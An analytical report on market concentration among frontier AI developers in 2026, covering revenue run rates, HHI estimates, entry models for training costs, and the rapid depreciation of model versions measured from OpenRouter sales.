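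By late 2026, Anthropic led OpenAI in revenue, but estimates of the gap varied widely. Both companies report a run rate, which extrapolates recent revenue to a full year. Anthropic's was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), which cites a filing with the US securities regulator. OpenAI's was $50 billion earlier that month, according to Mills's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026), but in late November Parekh's *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026) still put it at about $70 billion. Anthropic's run rate was therefore about 60 percent higher than OpenAI's by Mills's figure, or about 16 percent higher by Parekh's.

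The lower figure for OpenAI seems more likely. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put OpenAI's run rate at just over $40 billion in late August, so it would have had to grow by about three quarters within weeks to reach $70 billion by early October. Run rates can also mislead when growth changes. According to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026), the filing that showed Anthropic's latest surge included a warning that growth might slow sharply.

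Revenue is a poor measure of consumer use. Parekh estimates that hundreds of millions of people use AI every day, most of them for free. A company could therefore have most of the world's chatbot users but a much smaller share of global AI revenue.

### How the lead has changed

In September 2023, the economists Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek described a market led by OpenAI, which had most of the revenue and whose GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. Fourteen months later, their revised paper, *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), described fierce competition. By then, 16 laboratories had models that scored above the original GPT-4 on a leaderboard where users compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. The four leading laboratories were so close that users would prefer the top model's answer to the fourth-ranked model's only 57.7 percent of the time.

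Korinek and Vipra still expected economies of scale to push the market towards concentration, but their account of the present had changed. Musk's xAI, one of the top four, had existed for only 17 months when it reached third place. They took this as a sign that others could enter the market if they were willing to spend enough.

Sales changed more slowly than model rankings. At the end of 2023, OpenAI had 39 percent of spending on generative AI, Microsoft 30 percent and Google 7 percent. Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, so the two were arguably one competitor. The three companies contribute 2,470 points to the HHI if counted separately, and 4,810 if OpenAI and Microsoft are counted as one.

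The lead in revenue has changed hands only once since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, although the lead in capability has changed many times. OpenAI kept its lead in revenue when Anthropic briefly took first place on the leaderboard in March 2024, and again when Google took it in August. OpenAI then released an update and regained first place. In Menlo's surveys, OpenAI had lost its lead among corporate buyers by mid-2025. It lost first place among Ramp's customers in May 2026, when Anthropic reached 41 percent to OpenAI's 39. By then Anthropic had also overtaken it in total revenue. Anthropic's run rate grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. In Parekh's November 2026 comparison, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the same score.

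The number of language model developers also grew, from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, according to the OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*. Over the same period, the number of active models rose from 22 to 453. The OECD also finds that eight developers now have a model that offers the best performance available at its price, up from two developers three years ago. A model typically keeps this position for only a few months.

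A small, cheap model is on this price-performance frontier if no better model costs as little, so the eight developers there are not necessarily all at the frontier of capability. The OECD itself describes the market as highly oligopolistic because entry is expensive.

### Open-weight and Chinese models

This measurement problem is most extreme for Chinese developers. By Akimitsu's figures, Chinese open-weight models had about 66 percent of usage on OpenRouter in July 2026, and American developers had 33 percent. Yet in Menlo's survey of American companies in late 2025, the share of Chinese open-weight models was 1 percent. Growth between the two dates may explain some of the difference, but most of it is probably due to who was buying. OpenRouter attracts start-ups and independent programmers, while large American companies have been wary of Chinese models. The share of open-weight models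 from all countries in Menlo's survey was 11 percent, down from 19 percent a year earlier. Menlo attributes the decline partly to the lack of progress in Meta's Llama models.

Measuring concentration by downloads gives a third result. Longpre and colleagues analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, where several of them work. They counted each user at most once a day and, to estimate current use, ignored models more than a year old, because outdated software often downloads these automatically. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese organisations had 17.1 percent of downloads and American ones 15.8 percent. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had 9.6 percent and Alibaba's Qwen 4.6 percent. More than half of downloads were of models released by individuals and international online groups, many of whom adapt or compress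 models that larger developers trained.

The largest share, 16.4 percent, belonged to one such group, the LM Studio community. The ten most downloaded developers together contribute only about 460 points to the HHI. In 2021, the index was roughly 3,000 or 6,000, depending on whether one counts developers or countries. But crediting downloads to whoever trained the original model would change the shares. Download counts are also a poor measure of use, since one copy may serve a single hobbyist or a company's entire customer base. They include image generators but exclude the closed models that earn most of the money.

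Akimitsu's count of frontier models gives a similarly low index for developers, about 490 in 2025, though it weights every model equally, however widely it is used. By country, the same models are highly concentrated. Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models that year and American ones 68, which together contribute about 4,000 points to the index. Akimitsu's national figure for 2026 is higher, at 5,539, but is based on only 23 models. The national figures matter to a government worried about depending on foreign suppliers, but they are of little use for measuring competition, because two American laboratories compete with each other as much as with a Chinese one.

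### What shares can show about market power

Market power is the ability to keep prices above cost, and in one standard model the HHI measures it directly. In Cournot competition, firms sell the same product and each decides how much to supply. The average margin, as a share of the price, is then

average margin = (HHI ÷ 10,000) ÷ elasticity of demand,

where the elasticity is the percentage fall in total sales when the price rises by 1 percent. With Menlo's HHI of 2,834 and an elasticity of 1.5, the margin over the cost of supplying one more unit is about 19 percent.

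Profit margins in a concentrated market depend on how firms compete. In Bertrand competition, two firms with equal costs undercut each other on the same product until the price reaches marginal cost. Their margin is then zero, even though the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, is at least 5,000. Korinek and Vipra thought the AI market of 2024 was close to Bertrand competition. Many observers believed that the leading laboratories' prices barely covered the cost of answering requests.

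Prices have continued to fall. The OECD's index, which adjusts for quality, dropped by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026. Kharazian found that the average price Ramp's customers paid for a given amount of text fell by 21 percent in one month. Falling prices are weaker evidence of competition than they seem, because costs have fallen too. If a developer cuts its price from $100 to $20 while its cost falls from $50 to $5, its margin rises from 50 to 75 percent.

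Losses are ambiguous for a similar reason. According to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*, Anthropic and OpenAI together spend over $30 billion a year more than they take in, mostly because of training. A developer can make a good profit on every answer and still lose money overall if it spends the proceeds on its next model.

Customers' behaviour suggests that market power is limited, at least for now. In the a16z survey, 81 percent of companies used or were testing models from three or more families. Less than a year earlier, the figure was 68 percent. These companies can move work to another developer if one raises its prices. But Wang and colleagues also found that switching costs were rising, and that many OpenAI customers kept using older models because those models worked well enough.

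Because no single number captures all this, *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (Aoki, 2026) proposes a dashboard for competition authorities. Besides market power, it tracks entry, innovation, changes in firms' positions, switching and access to strategic inputs, with weights that vary between technologies and over time. Frontier AI would score well on entry and changes in position, but badly on access to inputs. In 2023, Nvidia had about 90 percent of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, according to a figure cited by the OECD. The OECD also warns that companies active at several stages of the supply chain can favour their own products or restrict what rivals may buy.

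Low shares among model developers can hide this kind of power, because the HHI treats every firm as independent. Anthropic shares revenue with Amazon and Google, and OpenAI must pay Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue until 2030. Google therefore gains from some of the sales it loses to Anthropic, and has less reason to undercut Anthropic's prices. If Google and Anthropic acted as one company, the HHI from Menlo's 2025 shares would be 4,514 instead of 2,834. The higher figure is an upper limit, because a claim on revenue doesn't give Google control over Anthropic's prices.

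## How many frontier developers can the cost of training support?

A developer stays at the frontier only if it can pay for its next model from sales or investors' money. The number of developers a market can support therefore depends on what training costs, how much customers spend and how hard the developers compete on price. Two standard economic models make conflicting predictions about what happens when the market grows.

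### What a frontier developer spends

Anthropic published detailed accounts in October 2026, when it applied to list its shares. The table uses figures from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.163 billion | $16.286 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $2.334 billion | $8.945 billion |
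| Compute cost per dollar of revenue | $2.01 | $0.55 |

Anthropic also had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, so its operating costs were about $17.0 billion. Compute was 53 percent of that, and staff, data, marketing and everything else came to about $8.0 billion.

Most of Anthropic's compute spending went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers, according to Downing (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Over six months, Anthropic therefore spent at least $4.5 billion on compute for research and at most $3.0 billion on inference for customers.

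Computing for research includes experiments as well as the final training run that produces a model for release. Korinek and Vipra note that estimates of training costs usually cover only the final run. They cite an estimate of $130 million for the compute used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, and a finding that spending on compute for frontier systems had grown by a factor of 3.09 a year. If that rate had continued, a final run in 2026 would cost about $3.8 billion. Anthropic was spending at least $9 billion a year on computing for research, so even a run of that size would leave more than half for experiments and other models. The $3.8 billion is an extrapolation, and actual runs may have cost much less.

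Staff are expensive because few people have trained a frontier model and it takes years to learn how. Newcomers often have to pay a premium to hire from leading developers. Part of the cost of data is counted as compute, because developers can use models to generate some of the text they would otherwise have to collect or buy.

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, according to audited accounts seen by Zitron (2026, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*). Its revenue was $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that close to half of the spending went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute, though some of this may have been Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue.

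### Economies of scale and scope

Korinek and Vipra divide the costs of a model into three parts. Training it is a large fixed cost. Adapting it to a particular use, such as medical advice, is a smaller fixed cost for each use. Running it is a variable cost, which they describe as low. A developer that spends F on training and c on serving each unit has an

average cost = F ÷ units sold + c.

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on training, and serving customers costs 20 cents per dollar of sales. Its total cost per dollar of sales is 70 cents if it sells $20 billion a year, and 30 cents if it sells $100 billion. Anthropic's accounts show a similar effect. Its revenue rose fourteenfold in a year, while its compute bill less than quadrupled.

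Economies of scope come from using one model for many purposes. If adapting the $10 billion model costs $100 million per use, one developer can cover ten uses for $11 billion. Ten specialists that each trained and adapted their own model of the same quality would spend $101 billion. In practice, a specialist would probably adapt another developer's model, but then it would not be a frontier developer.

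How much a large developer gains from scale depends on how far its prices exceed its variable costs. Korinek and Vipra describe variable costs as low compared with the cost of training, but they were high compared with prices in November 2024. OpenAI then charged about $1 for 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) from its GPT-4o model, and the estimated cost of producing them was close to that. A developer that sells at cost has nothing left to pay for training, however much it sells.

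By 2026 the premise held much better, at least for Anthropic, which spent less than 19 cents per dollar of revenue on inference for customers in the first half of the year. OpenAI is probably in a worse position because it also serves a very large number of free users.

### Weights can be copied but chips cannot

A developer with a low average cost may still find it expensive to expand. Model weights are non-rival, but serving customers also takes chips, so a developer whose chips are all in use has to get more before it can serve new customers.

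In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose 47 percent from the previous quarter, to $17.0 billion, but its operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations. The short-notice compute cost significantly more than similar compute under multi-year contracts.

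Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8.5 percent of revenue, compared with 8.4 percent in the second quarter. If the second quarter had no similar charge, Anthropic's revenue grew by almost half without improving its operating margin. Inference is not necessarily the reason, because some of the extra compute may have gone to research.

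To avoid such prices, developers commit to compute years ahead. Rijo puts Anthropic's commitments at about $895 billion over the next two decades, or 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also plans to set up its own data centres. Long-term commitments give a large developer an advantage that has little to do with its intangible assets, since a newcomer without long contracts pays more for the same chips.

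Contracts to rent compute also bring a risk. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts these obligations with customers' freedom to leave at any time. A developer can't easily get out of a contract to rent chips, whereas it could resell chips it owned.

### If the cost of entry is fixed

The simpler model of entry assumes that every developer has to spend the same amount, σ, to have a competitive AI model. It also assumes that customers spend a total of S on AI whatever the price, so the elasticity of demand is 1, and that developers have the same serving costs and compete on quantity, as in Cournot competition.

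With N equal developers, the HHI is 10,000 ÷ N. The Cournot formula then gives a margin of 1/N of the price. Each developer has sales of S/N, so before paying for entry it earns

(S ÷ N) × (1 ÷ N) = S ÷ N².

Further developers enter as long as this exceeds σ. Entry stops when S ÷ N² = σ, which gives

N = √(S ÷ σ).

If customers spend $100 billion a year and entry costs $1 billion a year, the market supports ten developers. If entry costs $10 billion, it supports about three. The number of developers is the square root of customer spending divided by the entry cost, because each new developer takes sales from the others and also pushes down the price. The market therefore has to become four times as large to support twice as many developers.

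If S and σ grow at the same rate, N does not change. Korinek and Vipra describe the same relationship in words. Rising training costs reduce the number of developers that a market of a given size can support, which pushes the industry towards natural monopoly, while better models make the market larger. In 2024 they thought it unclear whether training costs or the market would grow faster.

Since then, the generative AI market and training costs seem to have grown at similar rates. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate of $3 billion for the market in 2023. By October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI alone had combined revenue run rates of about $130 billion, using the lower figure for OpenAI. This implies that the market grew a little more than threefold a year, close to the 3.09-fold annual growth in training costs. The comparison is rough, because the market estimates cover different firms and the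 training cost trend is older.

With current numbers, the formula gives between about four and six developers. If S is $130 billion, an entry cost of $3.8 billion, for a single final run, gives 5.8 developers. An entry cost of $9 billion, the minimum for Anthropic's research computing, gives 3.8. Adding researchers' salaries to the entry cost would lower the result, and including Google's revenue in S would raise it.

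However, Anthropic spent $9 billion by choice, to have a better model than its rivals. If its revenue doubled, it would probably spend more.

### If developers choose how much to spend

In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton built his theory around how much firms choose to spend before they sell anything. In some industries, firms can attract customers by spending more on research or advertising. As the market grows, the reward for having the best product grows too, so firms raise their spending. Sutton called this spending an endogenous sunk cost because competition determines its size.

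Let u be the quality of a model, measured so that customers will pay twice as much for a model with twice the u. Suppose that reaching quality u costs

F = a × u^β,

where a is a constant. The number β (beta) is the percentage by which a developer has to raise its outlay to improve quality by 1 percent. Developers choose their quality first and then compete as in the previous model.

Customers compare models by quality per dollar, so a better model has the same effect as a lower serving cost. If a developer doubles u, it needs half as many units to give customers the same value. In Cournot competition with fixed total spending, a developer with market share s has a margin of s and sales of s × S, so its profit before the outlay on quality is

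S × s².

If one developer has r times the quality of its N − 1 equal rivals, solving the Cournot model gives its share as

s = 1 − (N − 1) ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r).

When r is 1, the share is 1/N, as it should be. The number of developers then follows in three steps.

1. **The gain from better quality.** Starting from equal quality, s rises at the rate (N − 1)² ÷ N² as r increases. Profit before the outlay, S × s², therefore rises at the rate 2S × (N − 1)² ÷ N³.
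2. **The best outlay.** The cost of quality rises at the rate β × F. A developer stops improving its model when the two rates are equal, so 2S × (N − 1)² ÷ N³ = β × F.
3. **Free entry.** Developers enter until profit only just covers the outlay, so F = S ÷ N².

Substituting the third condition into the second removes both S and F:

2 × (N − 1)² ÷ N = β, or N + 1/N − 2 = β/2.

The size of the market and a both cancel out. The table gives the solutions for four values of β. Free entry makes F equal to 1/N of each developer's sales, which gives the last column.

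| β | Cost of doubling quality | N | Outlay on quality as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as much | 2.0 | 50% |
| 2 | 4 times as much | 2.6 | 38% |
| 4 | 16 times as much | 3.7 | 27% |
| 8 | 256 times as much | 5.8 | 17% |

Since there can't be a fraction of a developer, these markets have room for two, two, three and five.

If β = 4 and the market is worth $100 billion, each developer spends about $7.2 billion on quality. If the market doubles, each spends $14.4 billion and its model becomes 19 percent better, but the market still cannot support another developer.

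The theory also shows why the market in the earlier example could not keep ten developers. Each spent $1 billion in a market of $100 billion. With β at 4, a developer that improved its model by 1 percent would spend $40 million more and earn about $160 million more. All ten would therefore try to outspend each other, and most would eventually have to leave. The fixed-cost formula works only while the market is too small for extra spending to be worthwhile, which means below about $14 billion when the minimum outlay is $1 billion.

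Sutton tested the theory on 20 food and drink industries in six countries. Large markets could be fragmented where firms advertised little, as in salt and sugar, but concentration stayed high in even the largest markets where firms advertised heavily. He treated his results as limits on how fragmented an industry can become, so the values of N are better read as upper limits than as forecasts.

### What β might be for AI

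In this model, the market can support more developers when progress is very expensive, which may seem counterintuitive. If β is high, a developer that doubles its spending gets an AI system that is only slightly better, so it has little to gain from outspending its rivals. If β is low, higher spending gives a developer a clear lead, and few rivals can afford to keep up.

AI developers have unusually good information about what they get for their spending, because scaling laws, which Korinek and Vipra discuss, predict how a model's performance improves with the compute used to train it. But β depends on what customers will pay for that performance, which scaling laws don't predict. A small improvement in accuracy might be worth little in a chatbot but a great deal in a program that works alone for a day.

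If the 3.09-fold yearly increase in spending doubles what customers would pay for a model, then β = ln 3.09 ÷ ln 2, or about 1.6, and N is 2.4. If the same increase makes a model only 20 percent more valuable, β is about 6.2 and N is 4.9. These rough calculations attribute all of the improvement to spending, but some of it comes from better methods, so the true β is probably higher.

Either way, the cost of training can support a handful of developers. Moggi (2026), in *The AI Regime*, reaches a similar conclusion without a formula, arguing that the industry's reliance on ever more compute leads to concentration. Moggi also expects the leaders' advantages to accumulate through learning and data. Sutton's equations don't require such advantages, since all the developers in them are equal.

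### Why there may be more developers than the models allow

Both models assume that every developer sells the same kind of product to the same customers. In practice, different developers lead at different tasks. If each use needed its own expensive research, each might support two or three separate developers, but economies of scope make this less likely.

Another assumption in the models is that developers cover their costs, which OpenAI does not. It expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Its latest quarterly operating loss was $13.5 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). Investors cover the shortfall because they expect a much larger market later. Anthropic has needed investors' money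 less. It has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

Investors can therefore keep more developers in business than customers' spending would support, but only while they are willing to. Korinek and Vipra compare AI with digital platforms, where many firms lost money for years before a shake-out left one or a few. They suggest that rising costs already contributed to consolidation in 2024, when Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash like past railway crashes could let dominant firms absorb their rivals.

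Some developers have funding that doesn't depend on profits from their models. Meta could give its Llama models away because it earns its money from advertising. A government that doesn't want to depend on foreign AI may also support a developer that would never make a profit. Most of the state support that Korinek and Vipra describe is for chips, including a Chinese fund of $47.5 billion, but cheaper domestic chips would also reduce the cost of entry for Chinese developers.

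The price of a given amount of training compute also fell by about 25 percent a year in the figures Korinek and Vipra cite, as the compute used for frontier models grew 4.1-fold a year and spending on it grew 3.09-fold. In the fixed-cost model, halving σ raises the number of developers by 41 percent. In Sutton's model, cheaper compute doesn't change the number, because it reduces a, which is not in the final equation, and developers spend the savings on better models. If Sutton's model is right, cheaper training would help firms that are content to stay a year behind, but it would not make room for more developers at the frontier.

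### Few sellers, but not necessarily high profits

In both models, developers charge more than it costs to serve customers but spend the whole difference on training, so they have no profit left. This is true even with three developers, when the margin is a third of the price. An investor could therefore be right that only three will survive and still earn no more than a normal return.

Fiercer price competition makes it harder for developers to recover the cost of training, so it can leave fewer of them in the market when their models are close substitutes. Under Bertrand competition, where the price falls to the serving cost, two developers with identical models recover nothing they spent on training. Unless an outsider covers its losses, one of them will eventually give up, and the other can then raise its price.

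Limited chips soften this competition. A developer with enough chips to serve only a third of the market cannot take all of its rivals' customers by undercutting them. David Kreps and José Scheinkman proved in 1983 that when firms build capacity first and set prices afterwards, prices can end up the same as in Cournot's model. This protection disappears if developers have ordered too many chips, because each developer then gains from renting out its idle chips at any price above the cost of electricity.

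*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) treats the number of sellers and their profits as separate questions. Its four scenarios for the AI market depend on whether models become interchangeable and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Who is well placed to profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Firms that build applications or control distribution |
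| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Owners of infrastructure |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only for general uses | Low | Firms with their own data and close ties to an industry |
| Big AI | No | High | The leading developers |

The Brent Crude AI and Big AI scenarios both have few developers, but the developers earn the oligopoly profits needed to justify their stock market valuations only in Big AI. In Brent Crude AI, named after a grade of oil, customers don't care whose model they use. Suppliers of chips and compute do well in all four scenarios.

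Brent Crude AI looks the least stable of the four. Developers that sell interchangeable models still have to pay for training, so they need scarce capacity or outside money to keep prices above the cost of serving customers. Oil capacity is scarce because no one can open a new field quickly, but AI capacity is scarce only while chips are short.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In *A Change in AI Strategy*, the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) thinks models may already be commodities. He reports that OpenAI cut the price of its Luna model by more than 80 percent to win customers, and that model prices fell by 41 percent while use rose by 50 percent. If both figures cover the same purchases, total spending fell by about 11 percent. But Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year was more than five times what it spent on inference for customers. Anthropic could not have charged that much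 if its customers had thought a cheaper model was just as good.

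## How fast does a trained model lose its value?

The cost of staying at the frontier depends partly on how long each model keeps earning money. Economic depreciation is the rate at which an asset's earning power falls with age. A delivery van depreciates through wear and through obsolescence, as better vans come out. Model weights don't wear out, so only obsolescence can reduce what they earn.

National accountants had no measured depreciation rate for trained models until December 2026, when Zhang and colleagues published one. They estimated it from weekly sales of 358 model versions from 41 developers on OpenRouter, from February 2024 to October 2026. A version is one fixed set of weights with its own name and price, so a model and its successor count as separate products.

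### The first year of a frontier version

The median frontier version of a model loses half of its revenue share in twelve weeks, three quarters in twenty weeks and 96 percent in a year. Zhang and colleagues measure these losses from four weeks after launch, because customers take time to adopt a new model. They count a version as frontier if its test scores are in the top tenth of all models on sale in the week it launches. One such version, GPT-4o, reached 18 percent of paid revenue on OpenRouter but had less than 1 percent a year after its launch.

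The study gives its rates in log points, which are easy to convert:

share left after a year = e^(−yearly rate).

In the central estimate, a version's share falls by 3.2 log points a year, which leaves it with about 4 percent of that share after one year (e^(−3.2) ≈ 0.04). Other measures give a decline of 2.4 to 3.6 log points, or a loss of 91 to 97 percent.

Revenue fell much less than share. Among the 28 frontier versions still on sale after a year, the median share fell by 91 percent. But spending on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold over the same period, so the median version's revenue was only 8 percent lower. This group excludes versions that developers had already withdrawn, which lost share faster.

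OpenRouter also grew faster than the industry. If it had grown only as fast as OpenAI's or Anthropic's revenue, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67 to 78 percent. Depreciation refers to the fall in a version's market share, because market growth raises the earnings of old and new versions alike, but a developer trying to recover training costs cares about revenue in dollars.

### How rivals' progress makes a model obsolete

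Zhang and colleagues explain the decline with a standard model of demand, in which customers choose between versions by capability, price and other features. They combine many test scores into one capability scale, whose unit is the standard deviation across models on sale. A version one unit more capable than another, and otherwise the same, gets about 15 times (e^2.74) the market share.

If a version stays the same while its rivals improve, its share shrinks at the rate

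decay = sensitivity to capability × (1 − own share) × rivals' yearly gain in capability.

The middle term is one minus the share, because a version takes no customers from itself. With a sensitivity of 2.74, an average share of 1.6 percent and a yearly gain of 1.03 units, the formula gives 2.74 × 0.984 × 1.03 = 2.78 log points a year. Other products took 2.56 log points of share from frontier versions in the versions' first year, so the formula's estimate is about 8 percent too high.

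Newer versions from rival developers took about four fifths of the share that older versions lost. Newer versions from the same developer took between a tenth and a third, depending on how readily customers stay with that developer. Price cuts explain almost none of the loss. Developers rarely change a version's list price, so the price of a given level of capability falls mainly because new versions offer more for the money.

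The figure of four fifths depends on an assumption about older models. Comparable rival models appear more than once every two weeks, so there are almost no quiet periods to compare with busy ones. Zhang and colleagues instead assume that versions at least 26 weeks old, with unchanged prices, keep a constant appeal, and use them as a baseline to work out which products gained. With age cut-offs between 12 and 45 weeks, the rivals' contribution is 76 to 90 percent, but with a cut-off of 52 weeks it falls to 53 percent. The lower figure is less reliable because few versions are that old.

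A better test of the formula is whether models last longer in uses where capability matters less. OpenRouter sorts its traffic into twelve uses. The table shows how long a frontier version takes to lose half its share in six of them, along with predictions calculated from the study's decay rates.

| Use | Share of classified traffic | Measured half-life | Predicted half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 9 weeks | 12 weeks |
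| Science | 10% | 15 weeks | 18 weeks |
| Role-play | 10% | 29 weeks | 18 weeks |
| Finance | 2.5% | 19 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Translation | 0.9% | no decay | 22 weeks |
| Health | 0.8% | 38 weeks | 22 weeks |

Across all twelve uses, measured decay averages 96 percent of predicted decay, and the formula is about as accurate for models released after the period used to estimate sensitivity. But it can be badly wrong for a single use, and it fails completely for translation, where customers keep adopting a model for most of its first year. The overall decay rate of 96 percent a year therefore mostly reflects programming, and a model sold mainly for translation or role-play would keep its value much longer.

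### Do companies replace models more slowly?

The OpenRouter data leave out companies with negotiated contracts. Zhang and colleagues expect these companies to replace models more slowly, because they have to test a new one in their own systems first. Consumer chatbots probably replace models faster, because developers usually switch everyone to the new version at release.

Some surveys of companies support this. a16z (2025) found that 67 percent of OpenAI's corporate users had non-frontier models in production, compared with 41 percent of Google's and 27 percent of Anthropic's. Some of these models may have been new and cheap, so the figures don't directly show how long companies keep old ones. In a16z's 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues found that 75 percent of Anthropic's customers had one of its two latest models in production, while 46 percent of OpenAI's had a version of GPT-5.2.

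Menlo Ventures found much faster replacement in its mid-2025 survey of 150 technical decision-makers at large companies and start-ups. Within a month of Claude 4's release, the share of Anthropic's users on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 83 to 16 percent. But only 11 percent of respondents had switched developers in the past year, while 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from the same developer. Menlo has also invested in OpenRouter.

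A model version may become obsolete almost as quickly among companies as on OpenRouter, but with more of its revenue passing to the same developer's next model. This protects a developer only if it has a next model to offer. It also protects existing business better than growth, because a customer can keep its old supplier and give new work to another. OpenAI's share in Menlo's surveys halved between the end of 2023 and mid-2025.

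### The version and the capability behind it

Training and research leave a developer with two assets. One is the trained version of the model, which cannot improve. The other is the data, methods, infrastructure and partly trained models that the developer can use to build the next version.

To estimate how fast the second asset fades, Zhang and colleagues looked at 47 releases that clearly improved a developer's position relative to the leaders. The gain then shrank by about 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, or 39 to 50 percent. This rate is much less certain than the one for versions. Its 90 percent interval ran from about zero to 1.1 or from 0.2 to 1.4, depending on the size of jump they counted. It is also based on test scores, whereas the rate for versions is based on revenue. The extra revenue from these releases did not measurably decline within a year, so the asset may last longer than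 the scores suggest.

The table compares the depreciation of both assets with the rates the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) uses in the national accounts and the useful lives large technology companies assume for their servers.

| Asset | Log points a year | Value lost in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | 3.2 | 96% |
| Capability carried forward | 0.5–0.7 | 39–50% |
| Prepackaged software | 0.80 | 55% |
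| Software written for a firm's own use | 0.40 | 33% |
| R&D at software publishers | 0.25 | 22% |
| R&D at scientific research firms | 0.17 | 16% |
| Servers, with a six-year life | 0.28 | 24% |

The fairest comparison for carried-forward capability is with R&D, since both are knowledge that a firm uses in later products. Capability loses value two to four times as fast as R&D. The difference between a model version and software is larger, but the official depreciation rates for software are partly guesswork, because the BEA had no studies of software depreciation to draw on when it set them.

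Official depreciation rates often start from how long an asset stays in service, which would be misleading for models. Developers keep a version available for a median of 16 months, but they announce its retirement after 11, when it has about 2.5 percent of its peak share. For a 16-month life, the usual method gives a depreciation rate of 71 percent a year, well below the measured 96 percent.

The difference affects how much the $1 billion model in the earlier example must earn to give its investors the 10 percent return they require. If the model loses value at a rate of 3.2 log points a year, its earnings after running costs must initially be 0.10 + 3.2, or 3.3, times its value per year. That is $3.3 billion a year, enough to cover the whole investment in under four months if earnings stayed at that level.

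### Counting models as capital

Statisticians need depreciation rates to count models as capital. Bontadini and colleagues point out that the national accounts spread AI across software, computing equipment and data rather than listing it as a separate input. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) propose treating all training as investment in "model capital". Their estimates could feed into a satellite account, a set of statistics published alongside GDP without changing how agencies calculate it. In a policy brief, *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (2026), they urge agencies to start work on one now.

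Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the computing used for training and research in the United States was worth about $110 billion in 2025, up from $45 billion in 2024. They had to assume that training took half of all AI computing, because developers publish so little about the split. They also give no depreciation rate, so their figure is for gross investment. Net investment is what remains after replacing the value that existing models have lost. With steady growth,

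net investment ÷ gross investment = growth rate ÷ (growth rate + depreciation rate).

Growth from $45 billion to $110 billion is about 0.88 log points. If all of the spending had gone into model versions, net investment would be 0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 3.2), or 22 percent of the total, about $24 billion. At the official depreciation rate for a firm's own software, it would be about $75 billion. The actual figure depends on how developers divide their spending between versions and lasting capability, which none of them discloses.

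### A lead that is open to rivals, or a race few can afford

Rapid obsolescence can be good for competition because a challenger with a better model doesn't have to wait years for customers to switch. On OpenRouter, a new frontier version takes a median of one week to become one of the ten most-used models in an application that adopts it. By the decay formula, even a developer with 27 percent of the market would lose 87 percent of its share in a year if it stopped releasing models and its rivals kept pace with the frontier.

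But every challenger faces the same decay once it has won. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a version can repay its training run only if its annualised revenue reaches 2.6 to 3.1 times the cost of the run within a month of launch. This assumes a 60 percent margin and a market growing about as fast as the largest developers' revenue. The $3.8 billion run extrapolated earlier would require annualised revenue of roughly $10 billion to $12 billion. Anthropic, with a run rate of $81 billion, could plausibly achieve this, but a new company would need very patient investors. Developers can lower this requirement by building several versions from one expensive base model.

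A developer that falls slightly behind also loses much of its market share. If a developer with 27 percent of the market slips 0.3 units of capability behind, about three and a half months of progress at the frontier, its share falls to 14 percent. If it moves the same distance ahead, its share rises to 46 percent. Because small differences in capability shift market share this much, developers have a reason to keep raising their spending, as in Sutton's theory of endogenous sunk costs.

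So far, developers on OpenRouter have turned over less than their models. Anthropic had the largest revenue in 106 of 116 weeks, although its share moved between a third and two thirds and no single version lasted. It released 8 of the 30 frontier versions, at a median of one week after a rival's. Only three developers had more than 5 percent of revenue throughout the year to May 2026. The HHI for revenue averaged about 3,500 in the last quarter of that period, three times Akimitsu's July figure for usage.

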